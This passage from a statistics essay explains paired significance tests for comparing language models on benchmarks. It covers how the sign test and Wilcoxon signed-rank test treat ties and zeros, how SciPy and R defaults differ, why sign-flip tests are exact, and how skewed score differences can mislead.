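This is b multiplied by a constant, so W⁺ and b put the sign patterns in the same order. The exact signed-rank test is therefore equivalent to the sign test, and both give a p-value of 0.041 for 15 wins and five losses.

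Software may not return that number. The normal approximation, with the variance adjusted for equal ranks, reduces to

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

whose square is the chi-square version of McNemar's test without a continuity correction. SciPy uses this approximation by default for 15 against 5, and so gives 0.025. Setting the function's method to "exact" does not help, because that option uses the distribution for distinct ranks 1 to 20 and gives about 0.053. Researchers with right-or-wrong scores should use a binomial test instead.

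### Items on which the models tie

Wilcoxon's 1945 paper did not cover differences of zero. He later recommended dropping them, as in the sign test. In 1959 the statistician John Pratt proposed ranking the zeros with the other differences, then leaving the zeros' ranks out of both sums. The zeros take the lowest ranks, so the other differences get higher ranks than they would if the zeros were dropped.

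Suppose the benchmark has two more items, on which the models tie. Dropping them leaves p at 0.055. Under Pratt's method the nonzero differences take ranks 3 to 10, and B's two wins have ranks 3 and 5, which add up to 8. Nine of the 256 sign patterns have a sum of 8 or less, so p = 18/256 = 0.070.

| Tied items added | Dropping zeros | Pratt's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.063 |
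| 2 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.078 |
| 4 or more | 0.055 | 0.086 |

Pratt's method makes the ranks more alike, since 101 and 108 are closer in proportion than 1 and 8. When the models agree on most benchmark items, there are usually many ties, so the result depends mostly on the number of wins. The sizes of the differences mainly separate patterns with the same number of wins.

Pratt kept the zeros because dropping them can make the evidence that A is better look stronger when A's results get worse. For example, with the 13 differences 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and −18, dropping the zero gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0171 for the claim that A is better. If A scores half a mark lower on every item, the zero becomes −0.5 and joins the ranking, and the p-value falls to 0.0133. Under Pratt's method, the same change raises the p-value from 0.0120 to 0.0133.

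SciPy's documentation describes Pratt's method as more conservative, which holds for the eight rubric scores. Here, however, it gives a smaller p-value, 0.0120 against 0.0171.

Geyer (2026), in *Fuzzy Rank Tests and Confidence Intervals*, objects more strongly, calling the removal of zeros, including in the sign test, cherry-picking that "can never be justified". Geyer treats a zero as a small difference that the measurement was too coarse to detect, and averages the result over all ways of breaking the ties. A cautious alternative is to count every zero against the apparent winner, which gives p = 0.105 in the example with two ties.

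Geyer's argument suits rubric marks, where two answers that both score 7 are probably not equally good. It is weaker for right-or-wrong scores, where two correct answers are a real tie that the sign test can safely drop. Wilcoxon's and Pratt's methods both keep the false-positive rate at or below 5 percent under sign symmetry, as long as the software counts the sign patterns exactly. William Conover showed in 1973 that neither method always has more power. Pratt's method is the better default for graded scores because it avoids the inconsistency, but a researcher who runs both methods and reports the smaller p-value can no longer rely on the 5 percent limit.

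### Differences of equal size

Whole-number marks produce many differences of the same size. Suppose the differences are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and −4. The four 1s share ranks 1 to 4, so each gets the average, 2.5, and the others get 5, 6 and 7. Fourteen of the 128 sign patterns have W⁻ at or below the observed 7, for a one-sided p-value of 0.109. Breaking the ties, in any order, gives the ranks 1 to 7 and a p-value of 0.148. The test can still be exact with average ranks, but the program has to count sign patterns using those ranks, because standard tables assume distinct ones.

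Rounding errors can make differences of equal size appear unequal. SciPy's documentation gives an example with four pairs of scores, in which three differences should all have size 0.05. Subtracting the scores in floating-point arithmetic leaves tiny discrepancies, so SciPy's function gives the three differences different ranks and returns p = 0.5625 instead of 0.5. Scores averaged over several attempts can have the same problem. If each model tries each item ten times, subtracting the counts of successes instead of the averages avoids it, because whole numbers subtract exactly. In May 2026, the R Project (2026) changed the defaults of the `wilcox.test` function in the statistical language R so that it treats nearly equal differences as equal and nearly zero ones as zero.

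### When software switches to an approximation

By default, SciPy computes an exact p-value for up to 50 differences if none are zero and no two have the same size. If there are zeros or ties, it goes through all the sign patterns for up to 13 differences and uses the normal approximation for more. The default output doesn't show which method was used. An older version of SciPy used the exact distribution only for up to 25 differences, so the same script can give different p-values on computers with different versions.

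R has changed more. Older versions used the normal approximation when there were ties, even if the user had asked for an exact test, though they did print a warning, as Viechtbauer (2021) pointed out on an R mailing list in *about a p-value < 2.2e-16*. Version 4.6.0 added exact calculations with ties, which the R Project (2025) had announced. According to the R help page *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, the default is now exact for fewer than 50 values and approximate for larger samples. Version 4.6.0 keeps zeros in the exact calculation, following Pratt, but drops them in the approximate one, so a larger sample can change how zeros are treated as well as which method is used. Version 4.7.0 keeps zeros in both.

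Applying these rules to the eight rubric differences, with some tied items added, gives four different answers.

| Software | Items | Zeros | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy, default | 8 differences and 5 ties | dropped | exact | 0.0547 |
| SciPy, default | 8 differences and 6 ties | dropped | normal | 0.04995 |
| R before 4.6.0 | 8 differences and 6 ties | dropped | normal, continuity correction | 0.059 |
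| R 4.6.0 | 8 differences and 6 ties | kept | exact | 0.086 |

In SciPy, adding one tied item makes the result significant, even though the function discards that item. This can also happen on a large benchmark. If two models' scores differ on only eight of 1,000 items, SciPy still applies the normal approximation to those eight differences and returns a p-value of 0.04995.

The approximation introduces little error when hundreds of differences are nonzero. With fewer, a SciPy user can pass a `PermutationMethod` to make the function recompute the statistic under many random sign flips. A report of the test should state the software version, how zeros were handled and whether the p-value is exact.

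### What the test estimates

A p-value does not measure how far apart the models are, but each test has a confidence interval and a point estimate for that difference. Geyer (2003) explains in *Stat 5102 Notes* that the interval contains the values the test would not reject, and the point estimate is what remains of the interval as its confidence level shrinks to zero. For the t-test, the estimate is the average difference. For the signed-rank test, it is the Hodges–Lehmann estimate, which Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann introduced in a more general form. This is the median of the averages of all pairs of differences, including each difference paired with itself.

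The eight rubric differences give 36 averages, from −2 to 7. Their median is 3.0, close to the ordinary average of 2.94. Four of the 36 are negative, which matches W⁻ = 4. The two numbers are always equal when there are no zeros or ties, so the test in effect checks whether too many of the averages fall on one side of zero. Leaving out the three lowest and three highest averages gives an interval from −0.5 to 6 marks, with 96.1 percent confidence if the differences are symmetric around some centre.

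In the population, the Hodges–Lehmann estimate corresponds to the pseudomedian, which is the median of the average of two independently drawn differences. If the distribution is symmetric, the pseudomedian, median and mean are equal. In *Estimates of Location Based on Rank Tests*, Hodges and Lehmann (1963) wanted estimates that could withstand gross errors in the data. If the difference of +7 became +70, their estimate would rise only from 3.0 to 3.25, while the mean would rise from 2.9 to 10.8.

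The pseudomedian, the median of the pairwise averages, is a poor summary when ties are common. If two models tie on 80 percent of items, both items are ties in about 64 percent of pairs, so the pseudomedian is exactly zero even if one model wins all the other items by a wide margin. Readers of a benchmark usually want the average difference.

### How many items the ranks save

When differences are normally distributed, the signed-rank test loses little information by replacing scores with ranks, although statisticians at first expected the loss to be large. They measure it with Pitman efficiency, which compares the numbers of observations that two tests need for the same power to detect a small difference in a large sample. For normal differences, the signed-rank test's efficiency relative to the t-test is 3/π, or about 0.955, which *Efficiency of nonparametric e-tests* (2022) describes as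 wasting about one observation in 22. The sign test's efficiency is 2/π, or about 0.637. If the t-test needs 100 items, the signed-rank test needs about 105 and the sign test about 157. Mood, in *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Two-Sample Tests*, found the same two efficiencies for the corresponding tests on unpaired samples.

Both figures depend on the shape of the distribution. If the differences have density f, which is symmetric around zero, and variance σ², the efficiencies relative to the t-test are

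signed-rank: 12σ² (∫ f(x)² dx)²

sign: 4σ² f(0)²

| Shape of the differences | Signed-rank test | Sign test |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.955 | 0.637 |
| Uniform (flat) | 1.000 | 0.333 |
| Parabola | 0.864 | 0.450 |
| Laplace (sharp peak, heavy tails) | 1.500 | 2.000 |

Hodges and Lehmann (1956), in *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test*, proved that the signed-rank test's efficiency relative to the t-test never falls below 0.864 for a continuous symmetric distribution. *On Hodges and Lehmann's "6/π result"* (2013) notes that the parabola reaches this minimum, so no better bound is possible. At worst, the signed-rank test needs about 16 percent more items than the t-test, and with heavy tails it can need far fewer. The Laplace row shows that the signed-rank test doesn't always beat the sign test. When most differences are tiny and a few are huge, their sizes carry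 little useful information about which model is better.

These are large-sample results for continuous scores, so they are a rough guide for rubric marks with many ties. They do not apply to right-or-wrong scores, where the sign test discards no information about the size of the differences. For such scores, the sign test has practically the same power as the t-test when the sample is large and the accuracy gap is small.

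### A benchmark for AI judges

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *DHP Benchmark*, used the signed-rank test to study language models as judges of writing. They damaged texts such as summaries and translations in controlled ways, for example by adding typing errors or replacing names with fictional ones. A model then scored the original and the damaged version separately on qualities such as fluency and coherence. The unit of analysis was one text, and the paired difference for each quality was the original's score minus the damaged version's. The test was one-sided, which is reasonable because a competent judge should score the damaged version lower.

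Wang and colleagues chose the test because it assumes no specific distribution and does not depend on absolute scores, so harsh and lenient judges can be treated alike. But it depends on the relative sizes of the score differences, and it still assumes that those differences are distributed symmetrically.

They combined the p-values for the different qualities and converted the result into a "discernment score", which is 1 at p = 0.05 and 2 at p = 0.0025. As printed, the unweighted formula for combining p-values omits the factor for the number of qualities, so four p-values of 0.2 would combine to 0.05. The score also tends to rise with the number of texts, even if the judge is no better at spotting damage. And because each test concerns a single judge, a higher score for one judge than another doesn't show that the first is better. Testing that would require a paired difference for each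 text, calculated as one judge's drop in score for the damaged version minus the other judge's drop.

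## Why the tests are exact, and on what conditions

For the eight rubric scores, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.29 and the signed-rank test gives 0.055. Although the p-values differ, both tests keep their false-positive rates at or below the stated level if every pattern of plus and minus signs is equally likely given the sizes of the differences. This condition is called sign symmetry, and the same short proof works for both tests.

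### The proof

If the eight sizes (0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 marks) stay fixed and only the signs vary, there are 256 possible patterns. A statistic such as the gap between W⁺ and W⁻, calculated for all 256, measures how lopsided each pattern is. Each pattern's p-value is the share of the 256 patterns that are at least as lopsided as it is.

At most 12 of the 256 patterns can have a p-value of 0.05 or less. A pattern's p-value is the fraction of the 256 patterns that are at least as lopsided as it is. For the least lopsided pattern in this group, that fraction includes the whole group. Since its p-value is at most 0.05, the group can hold at most 5 percent of the 256 patterns, which is 12.8.

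So far this is only counting, and sign symmetry supplies the probability. If all 256 patterns are equally likely, the actual result is a random draw from the list, and the chance that it falls in the group is at most 12/256, or 4.7 percent. For any number of items and any level α,

P(p ≤ α | sizes) ≤ α

This is true whatever the sizes are, so it is also true overall. It doesn't depend on a normal distribution or a large sample.

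A sign-flip test compares the observed statistic with the values it takes when signs are reversed. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, credit the general theorem to Wassily Hoeffding, who proved it in 1952 for any statistic and for other rearrangements of data as well as sign flips. Hoeffding's version decides at random whether to reject when the statistic equals the cutoff, which raises the false-positive rate to exactly α.

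When the full list is too long to go through, software can draw patterns at random. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a Python library for comparing language models, lists every pattern for up to 12 items and uses random ones beyond that. Random sampling need not weaken the guarantee. Suppose the program draws 9,999 random patterns, adds the observed one and reports the share of the 10,000 that are at least as lopsided as the observed one. Under sign symmetry, the observed pattern is one more random pattern, so the same argument applies. Leaving it out could produce a p-value of zero, which no finite list of patterns can justify.

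Other shortcuts break the guarantee. One is to use only the patterns that reverse exactly half of the signs, which an analyst might think fairer. Suppose A wins seven of eight items, all by the same amount. Reversing any four signs leaves a split of 5 to 3, so none of the 70 half-reversals is as lopsided as the data, and the p-value is zero, or 0.014 if the analyst counts the observed pattern. The correct p-value is 0.070. This shortcut would reject a true null hypothesis 7 percent of the time. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, describe the same mistake in published comparisons of two separate groups. They explain that the set of rearrangements must be a group in the algebraic sense, so that starting from any rearrangement in the set produces the same set. Unlike the set of all sign flips, the set of half-reversals is not a group.

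### One list, several statistics

The sign test and the signed-rank test use the same 256 patterns and differ only in how they measure lopsidedness. A third measure is the sum of the differences, which puts the patterns in the same order as the average difference does.

| Statistic | Patterns at least as lopsided as the data | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Wins minus losses (sign test) | 74 of 256 | 0.289 |
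| W⁺ minus W⁻ (signed-rank test) | 14 of 256 | 0.055 |
| Sum of the differences | 12 of 256 | 0.047 |

All three tests are exact under sign symmetry, but only the last gives a significant result at the 5 percent level. Because the result can depend on the statistic, researchers have to choose it before seeing the scores.

By the same proof, the tests remain exact when some differences are zero or equal in size. Reversing the sign of a zero has no effect, so each tied item only repeats every entry in the list, which leaves the shares unchanged. Average ranks and Pratt's treatment of zeros change the ranks, but the ranks still depend only on the sizes of the differences, so they stay fixed while the signs vary. For right-or-wrong scores, the sizes determine which items are discordant pairs. Reversing the sign of a discordant pair swaps which model was right, and counting the sign patterns gives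 the binomial probabilities of the exact McNemar test.

### Conditions that are enough

Sign symmetry holds if the differences are independent across items and each one has a distribution that is symmetric around zero. Independence lets us multiply the probabilities of the separate signs, and symmetry makes each of them 1/2. With m nonzero differences, every pattern of signs has probability

1/2 × 1/2 × … × 1/2 = 1/2^m

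The score differences don't need to share a distribution, and Hemerik and Goeman's version of the condition doesn't require it. Suppose models A and B disagree 2 percent of the time on each of 100 easy items and half the time on each of 20 hard ones. If every disagreement is equally likely to go either way, the number A wins has the same distribution as the number of heads in that many fair coin tosses. Unequal difficulty therefore doesn't raise the false-positive rate, and neither do different maximum marks on graded items.

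The sizes of the differences don't need to be independent either. *Consistency of invariance-based randomization tests* (2021) points out that differences are sign-symmetric exactly when they can be generated by taking a set of random numbers, related or not, and multiplying each by its own fair random sign. If a grader spreads marks widely on some days and narrowly on others, the sizes of the differences will rise and fall together, but the guarantee still holds as long as the signs behave like separate fair coin flips. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) assumes sign symmetry directly, without assuming independence, when it compares two neural networks, or two layers of one network, on eight separate portions of the same data.

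The tests are exact only if the signs are also independent. If a benchmark contains the same question twice and each model answers both copies identically, the two differences always have the same sign. Even if each difference is symmetric about zero on its own, half of the sign patterns assumed to be equally likely can never occur.

A small p-value is evidence against sign symmetry, which combines a claim about the models with a claim about the items. The p-value alone does not show which claim is false.

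### Fisher's coin tosses

Independence and symmetry are assumptions about how the data arose, so something in the study has to make the signs of the differences behave like independent flips of a fair coin. Fisher's *The Design of Experiments* (1935) showed how an experimenter can arrange this deliberately. His example was the 15 pairs of corn plants that Wilcoxon later used. Charles Darwin had grown the cross-fertilised and self-fertilised plants of each pair in the same pot.

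Two spots in a pot differ in light, soil and moisture. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin for each pair to decide which plant gets which spot. If the type of fertilisation does not affect growth, the opposite toss would have produced the same two heights with the labels swapped, so the difference between them would have had the opposite sign. Each difference is therefore equally likely to be positive or negative, however much the spots differ and whether or not anyone knows how. Fisher noted that a single toss that put all the crossed plants on the west side of their pots would not be enough, because light or air currents might favour that side throughout the greenhouse.

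Darwin's differences add up to 314 eighths of an inch in favour of the crossed plants. Fisher found that 863 of the 32,768 possible sign patterns give a total at least that large, and another 863 give one at least as large in the other direction. The two-sided p-value is therefore 1,726/32,768, or about 0.053. The t-test gives just under 0.050. Fisher intended the count to check the t-test, not to replace it.

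Darwin, however, had not tossed a coin, which Fisher called the "one flaw" in the procedure. Jacquez and Jacquez (2002) reexamined Darwin's description in *Fisher's randomization test and Darwin's data* and concluded that the plants were not true pairs. The best-known example of the sign-flip test therefore does not meet the test's conditions.

Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, call an analysis a randomization test if someone physically randomised the treatments, and a "quasi-randomization test" if the analyst only assumes that the members of each pair are interchangeable. The arithmetic can be identical, but the second test's assumption fails once someone finds a relevant difference between the members of a pair.

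Their reanalysis of a hospital trial in Melbourne illustrates the risk. Six wards lost their weekend health services one after another, in random order, and the trial tested whether patients then stayed longer. Reshuffling the order of the wards, the only thing the trial had randomised, gave a one-sided p-value of 0.083 for the simple difference in average (log) length of stay. Reshuffling the patients' wards or their months of admission gave p-values that round to zero. The confidence intervals for the effect were 0.30 to 0.42 for wards and 0.13 to 0.24 for months, which do not overlap. The wards had different specialties, so their patients were not interchangeable.

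### Coin tosses in a benchmark

Comparing two models on a benchmark is a quasi-randomization test in this sense, since nobody tosses a coin to decide which model is A. A coin toss would rarely help, because both models receive the same question. Darwin's experiment needed random assignment because the two spots in a pot differed. If both models give the same answer every time, the difference on each item is fixed, and no assignment could change its sign. A coin toss is useful when conditions differ between the models, for example to decide whose answer a judge reads first. But it protects only against the effect of the order. The assumption that each difference between the models is equally likely to be positive or negative still needs another justification.

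The randomness these tests require can come from the models' answers. A model's solve rate on a question is the probability that a freshly sampled answer is correct. If models A and B both have a solve rate of 60 percent on a question and answer separately, the chance that only A is right is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the chance that only B is right is the same. So if the two solve rates are equal on every question, the score differences are symmetric around zero, and they are independent if each answer is generated separately. This holds regardless of who wrote the questions or how they chose them.

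The drawback is that the null hypothesis requires equal solve rates on every item. Chandrahas states a null hypothesis of this kind for the sign-flip test: the two models are exchangeable on each item. This makes sense for a model and a copy that should behave identically, perhaps on different hardware. For two separately trained models it is almost certainly false, since each will be better at some questions. If their solve rates differ on individual items but have the same average, sign symmetry fails, which usually makes the test reject less often than its stated level.

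Drawing the items at random allows a weaker and more natural null hypothesis. Let s_A and s_B be the two models' solve rates on an item drawn from the item population, and let E stand for the average over that population. If each model answers once, separately from the other, then

P(only A right) − P(only B right) = E[s_A(1 − s_B)] − E[s_B(1 − s_A)] = E[s_A] − E[s_B]

The products s_A × s_B cancel, leaving the difference between the models' accuracies over the whole population. If those accuracies are equal, a discordant pair is as likely to favour A as B, even if A is far better at some kinds of question and B at others. This also holds for models whose answers never vary, with solve rates of 0 or 1, because the randomness then comes from which questions are drawn.

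| Source of the fair signs | Null hypothesis under which the signs are fair | What the result is about |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment within pairs | the treatment makes no difference to any pair | the pairs in the experiment |
| Random answers | on every item, both models' scores have the same distribution | the items in the benchmark |
| Random items, right-or-wrong scores | the models are equally accurate over the item population | the item population |
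| Random items, graded scores | the differences are symmetric around zero over the item population | the item population |

The last two rows differ because a right-or-wrong difference can only be −1, 0 or +1, so if its mean is zero, −1 and +1 must be equally likely. A graded difference can have a mean of zero without being symmetric. Dutz and Zhang (2025) prove in *Limitations of randomization tests in finite samples* that if nothing more is known about the distribution, no randomization test is exact for the hypothesis that its mean is zero, whatever statistic the test uses.

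### Are benchmark questions a sample?

For most comparisons, the guarantee of exactness depends on the items being chosen at random, and critics object that benchmark items are not. People write them to cover a syllabus, collect them from old examinations, or keep the ones that are hard for current models. The people who read the results also have different questions in mind from those in the benchmark.

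A made-up case shows how much this can matter. A company's questions are half law and half chemistry. Only model A is right on 16 percent of the law questions, only model B is right on 16 percent of the chemistry questions, and the models agree on the rest, so they are equally accurate on the company's questions. Each item in a benchmark is drawn independently from the same two subjects, but with a 70 percent chance of being a law question. On average, A will then be right in 70 percent of the disagreements. With 16 disagreements, the exact test at the 5 percent level will give a significant difference about 25 percent of the time.

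That is a false-positive rate of 25 percent for the company, but it is a correct result for someone whose questions are 70 percent law, because A is 6.4 points more accurate on that mixture. The test's arithmetic is sound in both cases, but its guarantee applies to the population that the items came from, which may not be the one the reader cares about.

Defenders reply that the item population is a modelling device. Miller uses it to get from the score on particular questions to the underlying skill that the benchmark is supposed to measure. The device is easier to defend when the population is defined concretely, for example as the questions that the same authors would have written under the same instructions. One can then ask how much the gap between the models would change if those authors wrote a new set. This definition gives the false-positive rate a clear meaning, but the items still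 have to behave like independent draws, and the new set would not be any more like the company's questions.

Kotawala thinks that without the population there would be nothing to test. Ye (2026) takes the opposite view in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, which lists comparing two models on the same problems among the cases where the fixed benchmark is the proper target. In Ye's view, the variation between problems is not noise, because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems.

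The disagreement mostly disappears once we ask whether the models' answers vary from run to run. Kotawala is right if they don't. If the answers do vary, we can still test for a difference in the models' solve rates on the fixed items, because the answers themselves are random. This randomness is usually much smaller than the randomness from drawing new questions. Ye gives the extreme case of a benchmark where a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. The model's score never changes, but a method that treats the problems as fresh draws still allows for a good deal of noise.

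Real data can come close to this. Ye fitted a distribution of solve rates to real results and considered the share of problems that a model would solve at least k times in 128 attempts. Taking the median over k, the variance of that share was about 6 percent as large with fixed problems as with newly drawn ones. Many methods designed for newly drawn problems remain valid for fixed ones, but their intervals are wider than necessary.

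NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work of Keller and colleagues, describes the same pattern in results for 22 language models. Ordinary error bars were too wide for accuracy on the fixed benchmark but valid for accuracy on similar questions in general. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions. A researcher should say which claim the p-value concerns. Researchers usually make the wider claim, for which the relevant source of chance is the random selection of questions, even though the assumption that benchmark questions are a random sample is weak.

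In some studies the questions really are a random sample. A team with a bank of 12,000 questions and money to run 500 can let a random number generator choose the 500, and a company can draw questions at random from its own records. The population is then a real list, and the questions have been physically randomised. For right-or-wrong scores, this is the closest a benchmark comparison gets to the coin tosses Fisher wanted. Because the questions are drawn without replacement, the disagreements split slightly more evenly than coin tosses would, which makes the test conservative.

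### What exactness leaves out

As earlier examples showed, an exact test can have very little power, and its p-value does not measure the size of a gap. Ritzwoller and colleagues point out that even when a sign-flip test's false-positive rate is exact, its power and the sample size it needs generally have to be calculated with large-sample approximations. Power can be seriously lacking even on big benchmarks. Kotawala found that among the ten highest-scoring models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine pairs of adjacent models were so close that 12,032 questions gave less than an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of the observed size.

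Construct validity, meaning whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named for, is another separate question. Kotawala notes that a benchmark can have construct validity and still be too small for a given comparison. Other benchmarks are large enough but lack construct validity. If a legal reasoning benchmark mostly rewards remembering famous cases, an exact test on thousands of its questions can reliably show which model remembers more of them.

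## Score differences that are not symmetric

Two models can have equal average scores even when their per-question score differences are not symmetric around zero. With graded scores, the sign test and the signed-rank test may then return a significant result in favor of one model almost every time. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the researcher meant by "no difference".

### Four null hypotheses

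| Name | What it means |
|---|---|
| Interchangeable | On every item, swapping the models' names would not change the probabilities of their scores |
| Symmetric | Over the item population, D is as likely to be +x as −x, for every size x |
| Equal wins | A is as likely to beat B on an item as B is to beat A |
| Equal averages | The average of D over the item population is zero |

If the models are interchangeable, the score difference D is symmetric about zero, and if D is symmetric about zero, the models have equal wins and equal averages. The converses are false, and neither equal wins nor equal averages implies the other. When items are independent draws, the sign test is an exact test of equal wins and the signed-rank test is an exact test of symmetry. Neither is an exact test of equal averages, which most leaderboard readers care about.

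Researchers who study treatments make a similar distinction. *Studentized sensitivity analysis for the sample average treatment effect* (2016) contrasts Fisher's "sharp null", that a treatment has no effect on anyone, with Neyman's "weak null", that its average effect is zero.

When each model gives one answer per item, scored right or wrong, D can only be −1, 0 or +1. Symmetry, equal wins and equal averages are then the same hypothesis, so asymmetry can't mislead. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, rely on this to check whether making a model cheaper to run has made it less accurate. When they reduced the numerical precision of part of Llama-3.1 8B, accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points, with a one-sided exact p-value of 0.000017.

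Interchangeability is still a stronger claim, even for right-or-wrong scores, since equally accurate models can be good at different questions.

A null hypothesis about the median difference is nearly useless on a benchmark with many ties. If two models tie on more than half the questions, the median difference is zero even if one model wins all the rest.

### Three cases with graded scores

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and on every item either A wins by 0.1 or B wins by 0.4. Only the probability that A wins an item varies across the table. The test results shown are for a sample in which A wins exactly the expected number of items.

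| Chance that A wins | Average of D | Split | Sign test | Signed-rank test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 80 to 20 | favours A, p = 0.000000001 | favours A, z = 2.6, p = 0.008 |
| 50% | −0.15 | 50 to 50 | p = 1 | favours B, z = −4.4, p = 0.00001 |
| 60% | −0.10 | 120 to 80 | favours A, p = 0.006 | favours B, z = −3.5, p = 0.0004 |

In the 50 percent case, A's wins are the 50 smallest differences, so each gets the average rank of 25.5, and each of B's wins gets 75.5. W⁺ is therefore 50 × 25.5 = 1,275. Under sign symmetry, it would have a mean of 2,525 and, after adjusting for equal sizes, a standard deviation of about 282, which gives z = −4.4. A researcher would be right to conclude from this result that B scores higher on average, but wrong to conclude that B wins more often, because the two models win equally often.

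In the 80 percent case, the two models have equal averages, and both tests favour A. In the 60 percent case, the tests are significant in opposite directions. The sign test favours A, which does win more often, and the signed-rank test favours B, which does have the higher average.

The three cases follow from three different cutoffs for A's chance of winning an item. The sign test tends to favour A when this chance is above 50 percent. The signed-rank test in effect uses the averages of pairs of differences. Here a pair's average is positive only if A wins both items, so the test tends to favour A when the square of the chance is above 1/2, or the chance itself is above 71 percent. A's average score is higher than B's only when the chance is above 80 percent.

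If A's chance of scoring higher on an item is between 71 and 80 percent, both tests tend to favour the model with the lower average. At 75 percent, a typical sample of 400 items gives a signed-rank p-value of 0.02 in favour of A, although B's average is 0.025 higher. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, warn about such "directional" errors in a related setting. A test that rejects far too often when two averages are equal will also reject far too often when they differ slightly, sometimes in favour of the model with the lower average.

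A bigger benchmark makes the problem worse. The table gives the probability that each test rejects at the 5 percent level in the 80 percent case, where the averages are equal. It also includes the sign-flip test of the average difference.

| Items | Sign test | Signed-rank test | Sign-flip test of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 21% | 7% |
| 100 | over 99% | 74% | 6% |
| 400 | over 99% | over 99% | 5% |

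### Consistent and erratic models

Differences of this shape can arise on an ordinary benchmark. Suppose A solves 80 percent of the questions every time and never solves the others, while B has an 80 percent chance of solving any question. Both are 80 percent accurate. If each score is the average of many repeated answers, A scores about 0.2 higher than B on 80 percent of the questions and about 0.8 lower on the rest. These differences are twice those in the earlier 80 percent case, so their signs and ranks are the same.

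If each model answers only once, the problem disappears, because each then has the same 16 percent chance of being the only one to answer correctly.

The asymmetry also disappears if both models are 50 percent accurate, because A then wins by 0.5 on half the questions and loses by 0.5 on the other half. It grows as accuracy approaches 0 or 100 percent. Rubric scoring can also produce asymmetry, for example if one model usually writes slightly better answers but occasionally makes an error that loses most of the marks.

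### Item-level changes in real models

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) provides the best evidence on the shape of real score differences. It compares successive versions of two small open models on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and its score on a question was the share of correct answers. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 38.6 percent between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and from 44.9 to 47.7 percent between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.

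These small gains were the net result of much larger gains and losses on individual questions. Cacioli used the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, which divides a change by its estimated standard error and counts it as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below -1.96. Qwen reliably improved on 306 questions and reliably worsened on 254, while the other 72 percent showed no reliable change. In half of the reliable changes, the score moved by 0.9 or more, which means one version almost always solved the question and the other almost never did.

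The Qwen changes are mostly too big to be noise, but the Llama results are weaker. For Llama, a change of more than 0.167 counts as reliable, so two extra correct answers out of ten are enough. Two identical models that each solve a question half the time would differ by two or more correct answers on about half of such questions. The method doesn't account for this because it uses the same standard error for every question, including the many that a model always or never solves.

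The paper also gives two different totals for Llama's reliable changes, 426 and 591. This affects the check against chance, which randomly swaps the version labels. A swap reverses the direction of a change but cannot create or remove one, so the check is in effect a sign test. The 95th percentile for improvements under random swaps, 229, fits a total of 426, but Cacioli compares it with 321 improvements, which come from the total of 591. The percentages for the full benchmark imply about 220 improvements out of 426, which is below 229 and so not significant. For Qwen the totals agree, and its 306 improvements narrowly exceed the 95th percentile of 299.

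Cacioli does not report whether the differences are skewed, but we can make a rough check using the Qwen figures. The 560 reliable changes have an average size of 0.77, and the net gain in accuracy equals about 56 questions. The improvements must therefore average about 0.80 and the deteriorations about 0.74. These averages are much closer to each other than the four-to-one ratio in the made-up cases, although similar averages don't prove that the whole distribution is symmetric.

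Within subsets of the questions, the score differences were far from symmetric. Among the questions that Llama 3 solved at most 20 percent of the time, 163 improved reliably and none got worse. Among those it solved at least 80 percent of the time, 105 got worse and none improved. Part of this is unavoidable, since a score of zero can't fall. The shape of D's distribution therefore depends on a benchmark's mix of easy and hard questions, and a symmetric result on MMLU-Pro may not hold on a benchmark made up mostly of hard ones.

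The direction of change also varied by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at the other three subjects, while Qwen 3 got worse at law and better at the rest. The hypothesis that the versions are interchangeable on every question is therefore hard to believe, even for models from the same family.

Using one answer per question avoids the asymmetry problem but gives less information about individual questions. When Cacioli compared the Llama versions this way at temperature zero, the comparison missed 179 of the 425 changes that were reliable by the ten-answer standard. Of the 329 changes it did detect, 83 were not reliable by that standard.

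### Testing the average

A researcher who wants to compare average scores should use a test based on the average. The sign-flip test of the average does well in the table above because randomly reversing signs produces about the right amount of spread, even when D is skewed. If the average of D is zero, each item adds E[D²] to the variance of the total. Random sign reversals add D² for each item, which averages E[D²] over many items. Rank sums lack this property because W⁺ and W⁻ can differ on average even when the two models have equal average scores.

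Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the test's false-positive rate approaches the stated level as the number of items grows, for any distribution of D with mean zero and finite variance. If the differences are normally distributed, the test also has the same power as the t-test in the limit.

Statisticians often recommend studentising as well, which means dividing the statistic by its estimated standard error and recalculating both for every rearrangement of the data. Building on work by Janssen, Chung and Romano proved that, for two separate groups, the studentised test is exact if the groups have identical distributions and approximately valid in large samples if only their averages are equal.

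Studentising would matter if the two models answered different questions. Suppose one model answers 100 questions and its scores have a variance of 0.16, while the other answers 400 and its scores have a variance of 0.01. If their true averages were equal, an ordinary permutation test of the difference would reject about 28 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Studentising brings this down to about 5 percent in large samples.

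In a paired comparison, however, studentising the average makes no difference. The studentised average is

t = √n × D̄ / √((ΣD² − nD̄²) / (n − 1))

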